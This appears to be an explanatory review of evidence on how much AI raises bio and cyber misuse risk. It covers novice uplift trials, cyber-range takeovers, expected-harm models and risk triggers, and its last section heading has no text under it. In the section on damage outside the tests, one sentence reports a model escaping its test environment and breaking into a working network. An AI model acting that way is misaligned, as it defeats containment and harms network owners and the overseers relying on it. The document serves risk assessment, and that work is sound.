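Researchers cannot ethically run a trial in which people try to start an epidemic or black out a city. They instead study safe substitutes, such as exam questions about viruses, laboratory work with harmless organisms, attack plans that nobody carries out and break-ins on simulated networks. In biology, they mostly measure how much AI helps novices. Like most trials of AI in useful work, these studies mainly compare people with and without AI, rather than people using stronger and weaker models.

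### Biology questions on a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices hard problems from eight sets of biology tasks. Ten participants from fields such as philosophy and English answered written and multiple-choice questions, switching between working with and without AI. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and most did one long coding task, either with or without AI. Everyone could search the web, and those with AI could also use several leading models from mid-2025.

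Novices with AI had 4.16 times the odds of a correct answer (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). This odds ratio appears in the abstract as 4.16 times "more accurate", but accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, or roughly 3.5 times. AI helped on every set of tasks except a virology design problem for which all participants received the key research paper. Part of the benefit on the other tasks may therefore have come from finding the right information.

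On three of the four task sets that experts also attempted, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. On a virology test, for example, the novices scored 28% and the experts 22%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so they might have done better with more time.

The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, models scored 49% and novices using models scored 25%. People who use so little of a model's ability may not benefit much when the model's own score rises. They could also become more dangerous without a new model, by learning to use the old one well.

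Zhang and colleagues let participants mix models freely, so the trial can't show whether better models give more uplift. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through the trial. About six participants (11%) used it, with no significant effect on the results, but a group that small is enough to detect only a very large difference.

### Biology in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI also helps novices with physical work. The researchers randomly assigned 77 novices to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, with goals but no instructions. The models' safety filters were switched off, so safeguards can't explain the results.

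The five tasks represented stages in building a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a type of virus that can't reproduce by itself. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks. The figures for individual tasks come from a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
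| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After seeing the results, they also combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI might have lowered the success rate by about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

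Participants' own ability also mattered. Higher scores on a nonverbal reasoning test were associated with 1.95 times the odds of success at cell culture in the internet group and 1.84 times in the AI group. Only the first result was statistically significant, but this isn't evidence that AI makes a user's ability irrelevant, because the two estimates are almost identical and a direct test found no difference between them.

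### Why this null result is not a plateau

The main result depends on the nine people who finished, four of the 77 with AI and five of the 76 without. If one more person with AI had finished and one fewer without it, the AI group would have been ahead. More people in the AI group succeeded at virus production (14, compared with nine), but only four of those 14 had also succeeded at cloning, compared with five of the nine.

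Before the trial, Hong and colleagues had assumed success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the much lower rate they found, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. An 80% chance would require about 400 people per group, or about 130 if 40% of the internet group had succeeded.

The trial did rule out some large effects. If AI had multiplied the odds of finishing by 4.16, as it did for the questions on a computer, about 23% of the AI group would have finished. That is 3.4 times the internet group's rate, above the upper limit of the 95% interval for this ratio (2.62). Mid-2025 models therefore helped novices less in the laboratory than on the computer questions, at least when measured by how many finished.

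Even a precise finding of no difference would not have shown a plateau, because a plateau comes after a rise, and this trial only compared using models from one period with using no AI. If success is equally rare in both groups, the models may be on the flat lower end of an S-curve, still too weak to help. Mistaking that lower end for a plateau would lead someone to expect no effect from the next model, even though the curve may be about to steepen.

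*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes an even smaller trial, with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. On their first attempt at a three-day task, three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded, compared with one of the five without AI. If AI made no difference, the AI group would have a lead at least that large by chance about one time in four. Staff helped people who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap between the groups.

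In their pilot study, Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend choosing a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, since otherwise there is little room for uplift. Hong and colleagues' trial came close to meeting that condition but lost most of its statistical power because almost nobody could finish with AI either. Romero-Severson and colleagues also recommend a design that avoids this problem, in which researchers split the work into segments and let everyone attempt each one, including people who failed the previous one. More people then succeed at something, and the researchers can see where AI helps.

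### What forecasters expected

The laboratory result surprised most specialists. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict it: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and superforecasters were closest, at 8% and 16%.

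Forecasters who had seen the results expected slow progress. Their median prediction for the AI group was 7% if researchers repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% if they repeated it in 2030.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3% before the forecasters saw the trial's results and 0.2% after. They then estimated the risk under hypothetical results of a repeat trial. The median was 0.3% if 5% of novices with AI succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did.

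Those three points lie almost on a straight line, and each extra percentage point of novice success adds about 0.02 percentage points to the risk of an outbreak. Forecasters evidently didn't expect the risk to level off in that range. But the points are opinions from people who had just overestimated the laboratory result.

### Wrong advice or unskilled hands?

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) weakens the view that the need for hands-on knowledge keeps novices from doing dangerous biology, whatever a model tells them. Many people had taken the low success rates as proof of this view. For the reanalysis, published in November 2026, researchers from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND went through the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the cloning task. Before any practical work, participants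 had to choose suitable materials and a method, which they could do entirely on a computer.

According to the original records, 60 of the 77 participants requested materials and 56 asked for the right ones, but only 12 succeeded. Many of the 56 had asked for several options at once and then used the wrong ones, so the low success rate does not show that clumsy laboratory work was the main obstacle.

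| Stage of the cloning task | Participants left |
|---|---|
| In the AI group | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Up to 41% of people with a workable plan succeeded (12 of 29), about twice the 21% based on the original records (12 of 56). Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice and had handled poorly worded questions badly. They also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes.

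If better advice had given all 60 people who requested materials a workable plan from the start, and 41% of them had succeeded, the total would have been about 25 people, or 32% of the AI group instead of 16%. This estimate is probably too high, because people who found the right plan despite bad advice may also be more careful in the laboratory. If the 31 who didn't find a workable plan had succeeded only half as often with one, the total would have been about 18 people, or 24%.

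Better cloning advice alone would not have enabled most of these novices to complete all three core tasks. Only 14 of the 77 people in the AI group (18%) succeeded at virus production, so at most 14 could have completed all three, compared with the 4 who did. The internet group did slightly better at cloning than the AI group, so the models' mistakes may have cancelled out an advantage from using AI.

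Hands-on skill still matters, because 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed anyway. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some techniques are easier to learn by watching. But more than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard without a mentor. Lack of hands-on skill is therefore a much bigger barrier for some tasks than for others, and novices can overcome part of it in eight weeks. If it set a fixed limit, success rates would stay the same as the models' advice improved, which only a repeat of the trial with newer models can test.

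Newer models may also still lack judgement about laboratory work in general. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave AI agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked what the laboratory should do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. This score is hard to interpret because the researchers reworked any task that an AI solver passed too easily, which lowers scores. The models' failure to use their knowledge without hints is more informative, since a novice is unlikely to supply the right hint.

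### Attack plans on paper

Planning exercises can include many more people than laboratory trials. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested an unreleased model with 527 non-experts, divided among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. Some participants wrote plans with the model, some with only a search engine, and some began without the model and used it to revise their plans the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had involved AI.

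The study, led by researchers at Amazon, counted uplift as "material" only if a score improved by at least 10% of its scale, the improvement was statistically significant, and both conditions held for new plans and for revised ones. Only the radiological scenario met this standard. Amazon then added safeguards, and on a retest the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The model may still have helped in the other three scenarios, since even a reliable improvement of 9% of the scale would not have counted.

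In 69% of the sampled chemical cases and 68% of the radiological ones, the experts also judged the model's instructions to be as good as those of an experienced teacher with a doctorate. Yet only the radiological plans showed material uplift. Excellent instructions add little if people can find equally good ones online, so testing the model alone can overstate the danger.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that general benchmarks alone can't predict these differences between domains, which is a good reason to test each domain separately. But they studied only one model, so their finding isn't evidence against a link between general capability and uplift. Uplift could differ between chemistry and biology and still rise with capability in both.

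The experts were also guessing how well the plans would work, since nobody carried one out. Hong and colleagues' results show how many people can fail in the laboratory.

### Do skilled users gain first?

A common objection to novice trials is that they detect danger too late. Skilled people know what to ask, notice wrong answers and have some practical experience, so a better model may help them long before it helps a beginner. Past attackers, such as the head of Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme, have often had training. If regulators wait until novices show uplift, trained people may have had dangerous help for years.

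The S-curve makes this objection more precise. Suppose a model raises everyone's log-odds of success by 1. A novice with a 1% chance of success would rise to 2.7%, while a partly trained person with a 30% chance would rise to 54%. A trial would need about 1,000 novices per group to detect the first change reliably, but only about 65 partly trained people per group to detect the second. The objection doesn't apply to tasks that experts already do easily, because someone who succeeds 95% of the time would improve only to 98%.

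The main counterargument is that there are far more novices than trained biologists. If one person in a million wants to carry out a biological attack, a country with 200 million untrained adults has 200 potential attackers among them, and its 200,000 trained biologists include 0.2 on average. Trained people would then have to be 1,000 times as likely to succeed to pose an equal danger. This may be a reason to worry more about novices in the long run, but not to wait for them to show uplift, because if trained people gain first, testing them gives an earlier warning with fewer participants.

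Neither laboratory trial can settle who gains first, because both excluded experienced people. Hong and colleagues found no sign that participants with more biology experience gained more from AI at cell culture. But nobody in the trial had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory practice, so this result is also limited by range restriction, here in the users' skill.

In a post for METR (2026), Luca Righetti, a senior author of the larger trial, urged researchers to start piloting trials with experts. Experts are harder to recruit than novices, and success is harder to define when the task is original research. Experts also differ widely in skill, but researchers can reduce that problem by giving each expert two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order.

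The post also points to a way to measure the effect of a stronger model. Most of the trial's $1.9 million cost was fixed, and adding another model would have been straightforward. Researchers could randomly assign people to use the internet alone, an older model or a newer one. The difference in performance between the two model groups would show how much the increase in capability helps participants, which is the information needed to set a risk trigger. Timing is a bigger obstacle than cost, since developers launched four frontier models during the trial. Righetti proposes repeating such trials about twice a year and using the results to check the quicker benchmark tests run in between.

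### Break-ins on simulated networks

Cyberattacks need no hands-on laboratory skill, and models can attempt them without a human user. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete its 32 steps.

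The table's April 2026 results come from The Decoder. The later results for the first two ranges come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and the run counts for the newest range, Zero Energy, come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

| Range | Model | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None |
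| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

With ten runs each, the difference between three takeovers and six could easily be luck. On Zero Energy, the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and the two newer models is too large to be luck. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

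Zero Energy is also a harder and more realistic test. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its builders didn't plant a way in, so the models had to find unintended weaknesses. On this evidence, models' ability to break into networks was still rising steeply at the end of 2026.

Whether the rise looks gradual or sudden depends on the measure. On The Last Ones, the average number of completed steps rose from 16 with Opus 4.6 to 22 with the April version of Mythos Preview, while complete takeovers rose from none to three in ten attempts. A regulator who looked only at takeovers would have seen no danger in Opus 4.6, although it was already getting halfway through the attack.

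The newest results can't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra is more dangerous than GPT-6 Astra, because both succeeded in every completed run. AISI has had the same problem with its shorter cyber tasks. It uses them to estimate the length of task, measured in expert working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. To keep results comparable, AISI had limited how much text each model could process, but Mythos Preview still completed all six of the longest tasks every time. Without that limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a task length.

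### Damage outside the tests

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the Zero Energy test, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could do with the released versions. The older ranges had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. In its report on the trend, AISI acknowledged that its evidence doesn't show how these abilities would work against real systems that are defended.

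Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) lists a real espionage campaign, which Anthropic reported in autumn 2025, in which AI did nearly all the work. In July 2026, a model escaped from its test environment and broke into a working network in the Hugging Face incident. A month later, suspected Chinese state hackers reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services, so it has an interest in describing the threat as urgent, but these cases show that AI-run intrusions aren't confined to simulations.

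Three incidents can't show how harm changes with capability, especially without figures for the losses, the failed attempts and the number of users.

No data connect a model's capability score to the amount of harm done with it, in either biology or cyber. The biology trials measure how well people answer questions, do harmless laboratory work or write plans. The cyber ranges measure what a model can do to a simulated network. To estimate actual damage from these results, an analyst has to assume how many people will attempt an attack, how many will get past safeguards and defences, and how much damage each successful attack will do.

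The cyber assumptions are especially uncertain because defenders can use the same models as attackers. Suppose a new model doubles the number of security flaws attackers can find, but defenders use it to repair half of those flaws first. Attackers then have as many usable flaws as before, so the damage might not change, even though the new model scores much higher on tests. If defenders repair only a tenth of the flaws, attackers have 1.8 times as many as before.

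Measuring whether stronger models make harm more likely would require records of both failed and successful attacks. Each record would need to include the model involved, its safeguards, the amount of use and the losses. Developers can see some of the attempts, and victims and their insurers know most of the losses. Until they combine these records, nobody can calculate the harm per attempt for each generation of models.

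## Modelling how capability turns into expected harm

Without good records of real attacks, analysts estimate harm by breaking it into parts and multiplying them. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use this formula for each kind of attack:

expected harm = N × P × h

Expected harm per year is the number of attempts per year (N), times the chance that an attempt succeeds (P), times the average damage from a success (h). For example, 1,000 attempts a year with a 5% success rate and $200,000 of damage per success would cause an expected $10 million of harm a year. The harm that AI adds is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it.

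The formula follows a method that Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They also split N into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes. AI can affect all of these factors. For example, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) separately estimates how much AI raises the success rate, the number of attacks and the value of the targets attackers can reach. Because the factors multiply, moderate increases in several of them can produce a large increase in harm. If AI raised the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, success rate and damage by 50% each, harm would be about five times as high.

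### Chains of required steps

Many attacks succeed only if the attacker completes every step in a series. If the steps are independent, the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step. The table shows this product for six equally hard steps, and for the same six plus a seventh that AI doesn't help with.

| Success at each of the six steps | All six steps | All six, plus a step fixed at 10% |
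|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 80% | 26% | 2.6% |
| 95% | 74% | 7.4% |
| 100% | 100% | 10% |

In a six-step chain, raising success at each step from 50% to 80% makes overall success about 17 times as likely. The effect is stronger in longer chains, so a steady improvement in skill can look like a sudden jump in danger. Suppose a cyber range has 32 equally hard steps, and a run ends at the first failure. A model that gets through each step 91% of the time completes about ten steps on average and the whole chain only 5% of the time. At 98.4% per step, it completes about 25 steps on average and the whole chain 60% of the time, the rate that the later version of Mythos Preview reached on The Last Ones.

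A tool can also matter without completing any step by itself. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) describes a dispute over whether AI tools for biology add real risk if they only make some steps easier. The paper's admittedly subjective judgement is that the protein model ESM3 could ease four of the seven steps in a biological attack. If ESM3 made success at each of those four steps 20% more likely, say 60% instead of 50%, the chance of completing the whole chain would roughly double.

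### A step that AI doesn't help

With the seventh step's chance of success fixed at 10%, the overall chance of success cannot exceed 10%, however capable the model becomes. This is the best argument for expecting harm to level off while capability keeps rising.

Fixing the seventh step at 10% makes harm ten times lower at every level of capability, but it doesn't change the proportional gain from improving the other six. Raising each of those from 50% to 95% multiplies overall success by 47, with or without the seventh step. The curve flattens only once the other steps are close to 100%. From 95%, reaching 100% on all six would raise overall success by only about a third. If something then raised the seventh step from 10% to 50%, harm would increase fivefold, even though the model's scores on the other steps had barely changed.

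The bottleneck depends on the attacker. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* compares an attacker's resources to a ladder in which AI fills some of the missing rungs. A model can explain how to enrich uranium but can't supply centrifuges, so the explanation is nearly useless to a novice but might help a state that already has them.

Computer worms show what can happen when a bottleneck disappears. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) argue that the hardest part of building a destructive worm is developing an "elite exploit", which takes control of widely used software and spreads without anyone clicking on anything. In April 2017, a group leaked several elite exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed. Within two months, attackers had used them in the WannaCry and NotPetya worms, which Halstead and Righetti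 estimate caused about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively.

They also estimated that if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop such exploits with three months of full-time work, expected damage from the first major worm would rise by roughly $1–10 billion a year. This estimate assumes anyone can download the model and use it without safeguards. It draws on a survey of only about 20 experts and forecasters, so it is no more than a rough guide to the scale.

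### Several ways to succeed

Sometimes an attacker needs only one of several routes to work. To get into a company's network, for example, it may be enough either to trick an employee or to exploit a software flaw. With three independent routes, the chance that at least one works is:

1 − (1 − p)³

If any one of three independent routes is enough for success and each works 10% of the time, the overall chance of success is 27%. It rises to 88% when each route works 50% of the time, and to 99% at 80%. In this case, most of the increase in danger comes early, and the danger levels off while models are still far from perfect at any single route.

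Alternative routes also weaken a bottleneck. If an attacker has three independent ways past the step fixed at 10%, each with a 10% chance of working, the cap rises from 10% to 27%. Anterola and colleagues note that some of the physical stages in biology have substitutes, so a single low probability for such a stage understates the risk. A model that finds a new way around an obstacle has the same effect, even if it doesn't make the obstacle easier to overcome.

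### Are the steps independent?

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that most current risk models assume independence, and that the assumption is "rarely justified". A model that is good at writing malware, for example, is probably also good at helping it evade detection.

When an attack requires a chain of steps, wrongly assuming that success at each step is independent makes the danger look too small. Suppose there are six steps, and attackers succeed at each one 50% of the time on average. If all attackers are equally able, 1.6% of them complete the chain. If half of them succeed at each step 80% of the time and the other half 20%, the average is still 50%, but 13% complete the chain, about eight times as many. Nearly all of those who complete it come from the more able half.

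The laboratory trial with 153 novices shows the same thing. If success at each of the three core tasks had been independent of the others, 2.0% of the AI group and 1.2% of the internet group would have completed all three, but 5.2% and 6.6% did. Across both groups, nine people succeeded, compared with the two or three expected under independence, and that gap is too large to be due to chance.

The error from assuming that steps are independent is largest when the chance of success at each step is low. If each of six steps has a 50% chance of success, the true chance of completing all six could be as high as 50%, which is 32 times the estimate of 1.6%. At 95% per step, it could be as high as 95%, compared with an estimate of 74%. The assumption also makes the rise in harm look more abrupt than it is, because it understates the danger of weak models far more than that of strong ones.

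For alternative routes, assuming independence overestimates success instead of underestimating it. With the same mix of attackers and three routes, any one of which is enough, overall success is 74% rather than 88%, because people who fail at one route tend to fail at the others too.

Analysts can avoid the problem by estimating the chance of success at each step only among those who completed all the earlier ones. Multiplying these chances gives the right answer even when the steps are related. In the mixed group, the chance would rise from 50% at the first step to 68% at the second, because most of those still trying are from the abler half. But a trial that lets everyone attempt every step measures the success rate across the whole group, and multiplying those rates would give 1.6% again.

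N, P and h can also be correlated. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) warns that a capable attacker is harder to detect in the cases where the damage is greatest. Suppose half of all attempts each have a 10% chance of success and do $1 million of damage if they succeed, while the other half each have a 50% chance and do $9 million. Multiplying the average chance of success by the average damage gives an expected harm of $1.5 million per attempt, but the true figure is $2.3 million. If the costliest targets are the best defended and the two chances are swapped, the true figure is $0.7 million.

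### How a small average gain can multiply the number of capable people

AI can also increase N by letting more people attempt something that used to be beyond them. Suppose an act requires ability 3 standard deviations above average, and ability follows a bell curve. About 0.13% of people can do it. If AI raises everyone's ability by half a standard deviation, 0.62% can do it, which is 4.6 times as many. In a population of 100 million, the number rises from 135,000 to 621,000.

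| Ability required, in standard deviations above average | Able without AI | Able with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 31% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.62% | 4.6 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.023% | 7.3 |

The same average gain has a larger proportional effect on harder acts. Only a tiny fraction of these people would want to do harm, but if AI doesn't change that fraction, the number who are both willing and able also rises 4.6-fold.

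A weak average relationship between ability and harm can therefore still be important. In the example, ability alone determines who can carry out the act, yet its correlation with being able to do so is only 0.12 because almost everyone falls short. A trial could also easily miss the effect. If each group had 77 randomly chosen people, the size of the AI group in the laboratory trial, there would be a 56% chance that nobody in either group could carry out the act.

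The calculation depends on how much AI helps people just below the required level of ability. If AI gave half a standard deviation only to people of below-average ability, it wouldn't enable anyone new to carry out the act, because they would all still be well short of that level. Bell curves are also less reliable far from the average, so the ratio of 7.3 in the last row is less trustworthy than the others.

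The history of computer worms looks like this effect in reverse. Halstead and Righetti report that individual hackers regularly launched major worms between 1998 and 2005. Better security then raised the ability required, and states carried out the major attacks of recent years.

The number of steps in an attack can determine whether weak or strong attackers pose the greater danger. Suppose 1,000 weak attackers each have a 20% chance of succeeding at each step, and one strong attacker has a 90% chance.

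| Required steps | Expected successes, 1,000 weak attackers | Expected successes, one strong attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.06 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.73 |

Sandberg and Nelson reached a similar result for biology in *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), using a model with a few powerful actors and many weak ones. In their model, the likeliest culprit is a powerful actor, but this quickly shifts to weaker actors as the number of steps falls. Montague (2023) disputes that many weak actors are the main danger, and argues that governments should look for the large, detectable research programmes that a serious biological weapon would require. The two positions partly agree, since Sandberg and Nelson also find that powerful actors are the likelier culprits when there are many steps. An AI model that removed whole steps would weaken Montague's argument.

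### Filling in the model for cybercrime

Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate of how much cybercrime costs the world without AI. The estimate comes from *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), which scaled up British and American surveys of victims and added spending on security. It is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and leaves out costs that are hard to measure, such as stolen intellectual property.

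Anterola and colleagues then divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack. For phishing (tricking people into giving up their passwords), they assume 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and $10,000 of damage per success, for a total of $80 billion. They assume that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add 16 million attempts (20%) and that 12% of these would succeed, adding $19.2 billion. Across all ten kinds, the added harm comes to $67.9 billion a year.

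Most of these numbers are their own guesses, which they say openly.

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Total cost of cybercrime | Lukosiute and colleagues, with a tenfold range |
| Division among ten kinds of attack | Guesses, chosen to add up to $500 billion |
| Extra attempts because of AI | Guesses |
| Success rate for attacks on large companies | Mythos Preview's six takeovers in ten runs on The Last Ones |
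| Success rates for other attacks with AI | Guesses |
| Effect of restricting access to the model | Guesses |
| Benefit of AI to defenders | Set to zero |

The result depends little on measured capability. If the model never completed a takeover on The Last Ones, the estimated added harm would still be $49.9 billion, because the guesses about phishing and other common crimes would stay the same. A much weaker model would presumably help less with those crimes too, but the calculation doesn't link those guesses to any test, so it can't show at what level of capability the harm begins.

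The total also counts only the extra attempts. If existing criminals used the same model and their success rates rose to the same levels, that would add another $96.5 billion, bringing the total to about $164 billion. Anterola and colleagues' general formula includes this effect, but their calculation omits it.

Leaving out defence has the opposite effect. *A Mythos moment?* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, says frontier AI strengthens both attack and defence, though the costs may favour attackers. If defensive AI prevented 14% of the original $500 billion, it would cancel out the entire $67.9 billion. Anterola and colleagues test a narrower case, in which defenders prevent up to three-quarters of the added harm from common crimes, and still estimate $30.7 billion.

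The guesses about access matter most for decisions about release. Anterola and colleagues assume that releasing a model for anyone to download would double the harm of ordinary public access, to about $136 billion, and that limiting access to vetted users would cut it to $0.3 billion. To bring the added harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under ordinary public access. Anterola and colleagues have no measurements to show whether any vetting system achieves that.

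Anterola and colleagues' two estimates of the success rate for attacks on large companies differ widely. Results from The Last Ones, a simulated network, give 60%. Multiplying the chances for each step, most of which come from a study of ransomware attacks on small firms, gives 8.4%. Ignoring links between the steps could explain part of the gap, but so could the lack of active defenders on the simulated network, and Anterola and colleagues leave the question open. Using 8.4% would lower the total from $67.9 billion to about $52 billion.

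We can't tell from real-world statistics which version is right. The added harm is about 14% of a baseline that could be wrong by a factor of two or more, and Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that the data are too incomplete to show gradual increases caused by AI. Yet even a 0.2% rise would add $1 billion in harm a year.

The baseline is also a poor guide to disasters, because it consists mostly of small crimes. Halstead and Righetti think modest changes to the code of WannaCry or NotPetya could have caused around $100 billion in damage. If nine worms in ten cause $1 billion of damage and the tenth causes $100 billion, the average is $10.9 billion, and an estimate based on only the first nine would be more than ten times too low. There is even less evidence about power grid disasters. According to a report listed on GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, a catastrophic cyberattack on the US grid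 would have to cause about 10,000 times as much disruption as any grid cyberattack so far.

### Why there is no figure for biology

Anterola and colleagues apply the same formula to biological attacks but decline to calculate a result. Sophisticated attacks are so rare that N is close to zero in the historical record. Nobody has observed how often attackers complete the whole chain, and the number of casualties per success is hypothetical. Biological attacks therefore lack the kind of data that can correct a bad guess about any of the three factors in cybercrime.

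They also found no test that could serve the same purpose as The Last Ones. A suitable test would cover the whole chain, leave room for higher scores and have independent confirmation. Existing tests mostly measure knowledge and planning, where models already do very well. The physical stages are the likely bottlenecks, and AI's effect on them is much less certain. Anterola and colleagues think better design tools and automated laboratories are already making these stages easier, so they treat the protection as temporary.

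Researchers can still make a conditional estimate, as Righetti (2025) does in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. As Murray and colleagues describe it, Righetti assumes a hypothetical result, such as a rise of ten percentage points in the share of science undergraduates who can make a dangerous pathogen, and estimates how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would become. A trial could test the assumed rise, but estimates of how many capable people would attempt an attack, and what would follow, still rest on expert judgement.

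## Choosing and checking a risk trigger

Developers have to decide when to add safeguards, but estimates of expected harm are still mostly guesswork, so they base the decision on something they can measure. The measures available earliest tend to have the weakest links to harm.

### What a trigger can be tied to

| Trigger | Assumption about harm | When the result is known | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
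| Training compute | More computing makes a model more capable, and so more dangerous | Before training starts | Better methods reach the same capability with less computing |
| Composite index | Dangerous skills rise with general capability | Days after training | Specialised models score low |
| Domain test | Attackers lack the skill that the test measures | Days or weeks after training | The best models reach the top of the scale |
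| Measured uplift | Volunteers doing a safe task resemble attackers | Months after training | Small trials miss real effects |
| Expected harm | Analysts can estimate attempts, success rates and damage | As soon as they make the estimates | The guesses decide the answer |
| Observed behaviour | Small incidents come before large ones, and people notice them | After something has gone wrong | The first incident is a disaster |

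Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers plan it in advance, so it gives the earliest warning, but models below a fixed limit become more capable as training methods improve. If those methods become three times as efficient every year, a developer could match today's 10²⁵-operation model in two years with about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, well under a limit of 10²⁵. A training limit also doesn't account for how long people run the finished model. On the simulated network The Last Ones, Anterola and colleagues report gains of up to 59% when models could process 100 million tokens (word fragments) instead of 10 million, with no sign of levelling off.

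A composite index rises with better methods as well as bigger models. Its link to danger depends on whether one underlying ability drives all the scores or developers improve many skills at once, and that is still unknown.

Domain tests measure the worrying skill more directly. Anterola and colleagues require that the best models still have room to improve on a test, that independent groups have reproduced its results, and that the skill it measures matters for the risk. They reject Cybench, a hacking benchmark, because top scores had reached about 93%. The trigger also has to specify the exact version of a test. The best success rate Anterola and colleagues cite on the full 1,507 tasks of CyberGym, another benchmark, is about 20%, but GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on a subset that OpenAI ran with its own software.

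Uplift trials come even closer to measuring real-world danger, but they are so slow that developers can release several new models before a trial ends.

As a trigger, observed behaviour needs the fewest assumptions but usually comes last. It can come early if the incident is a near miss. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI gave two reasons for strengthening its safeguards: the Hugging Face incident and preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's highest cyber level.

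A regulator can combine these measures, using quick early ones to decide which models need the slow ones. The early limits then have to be low. If a model gets safeguards only after three screens in a row flag it, and each screen catches 90% of the dangerous models that reach it, 27% of dangerous models get no safeguards.

### The rules in December 2026

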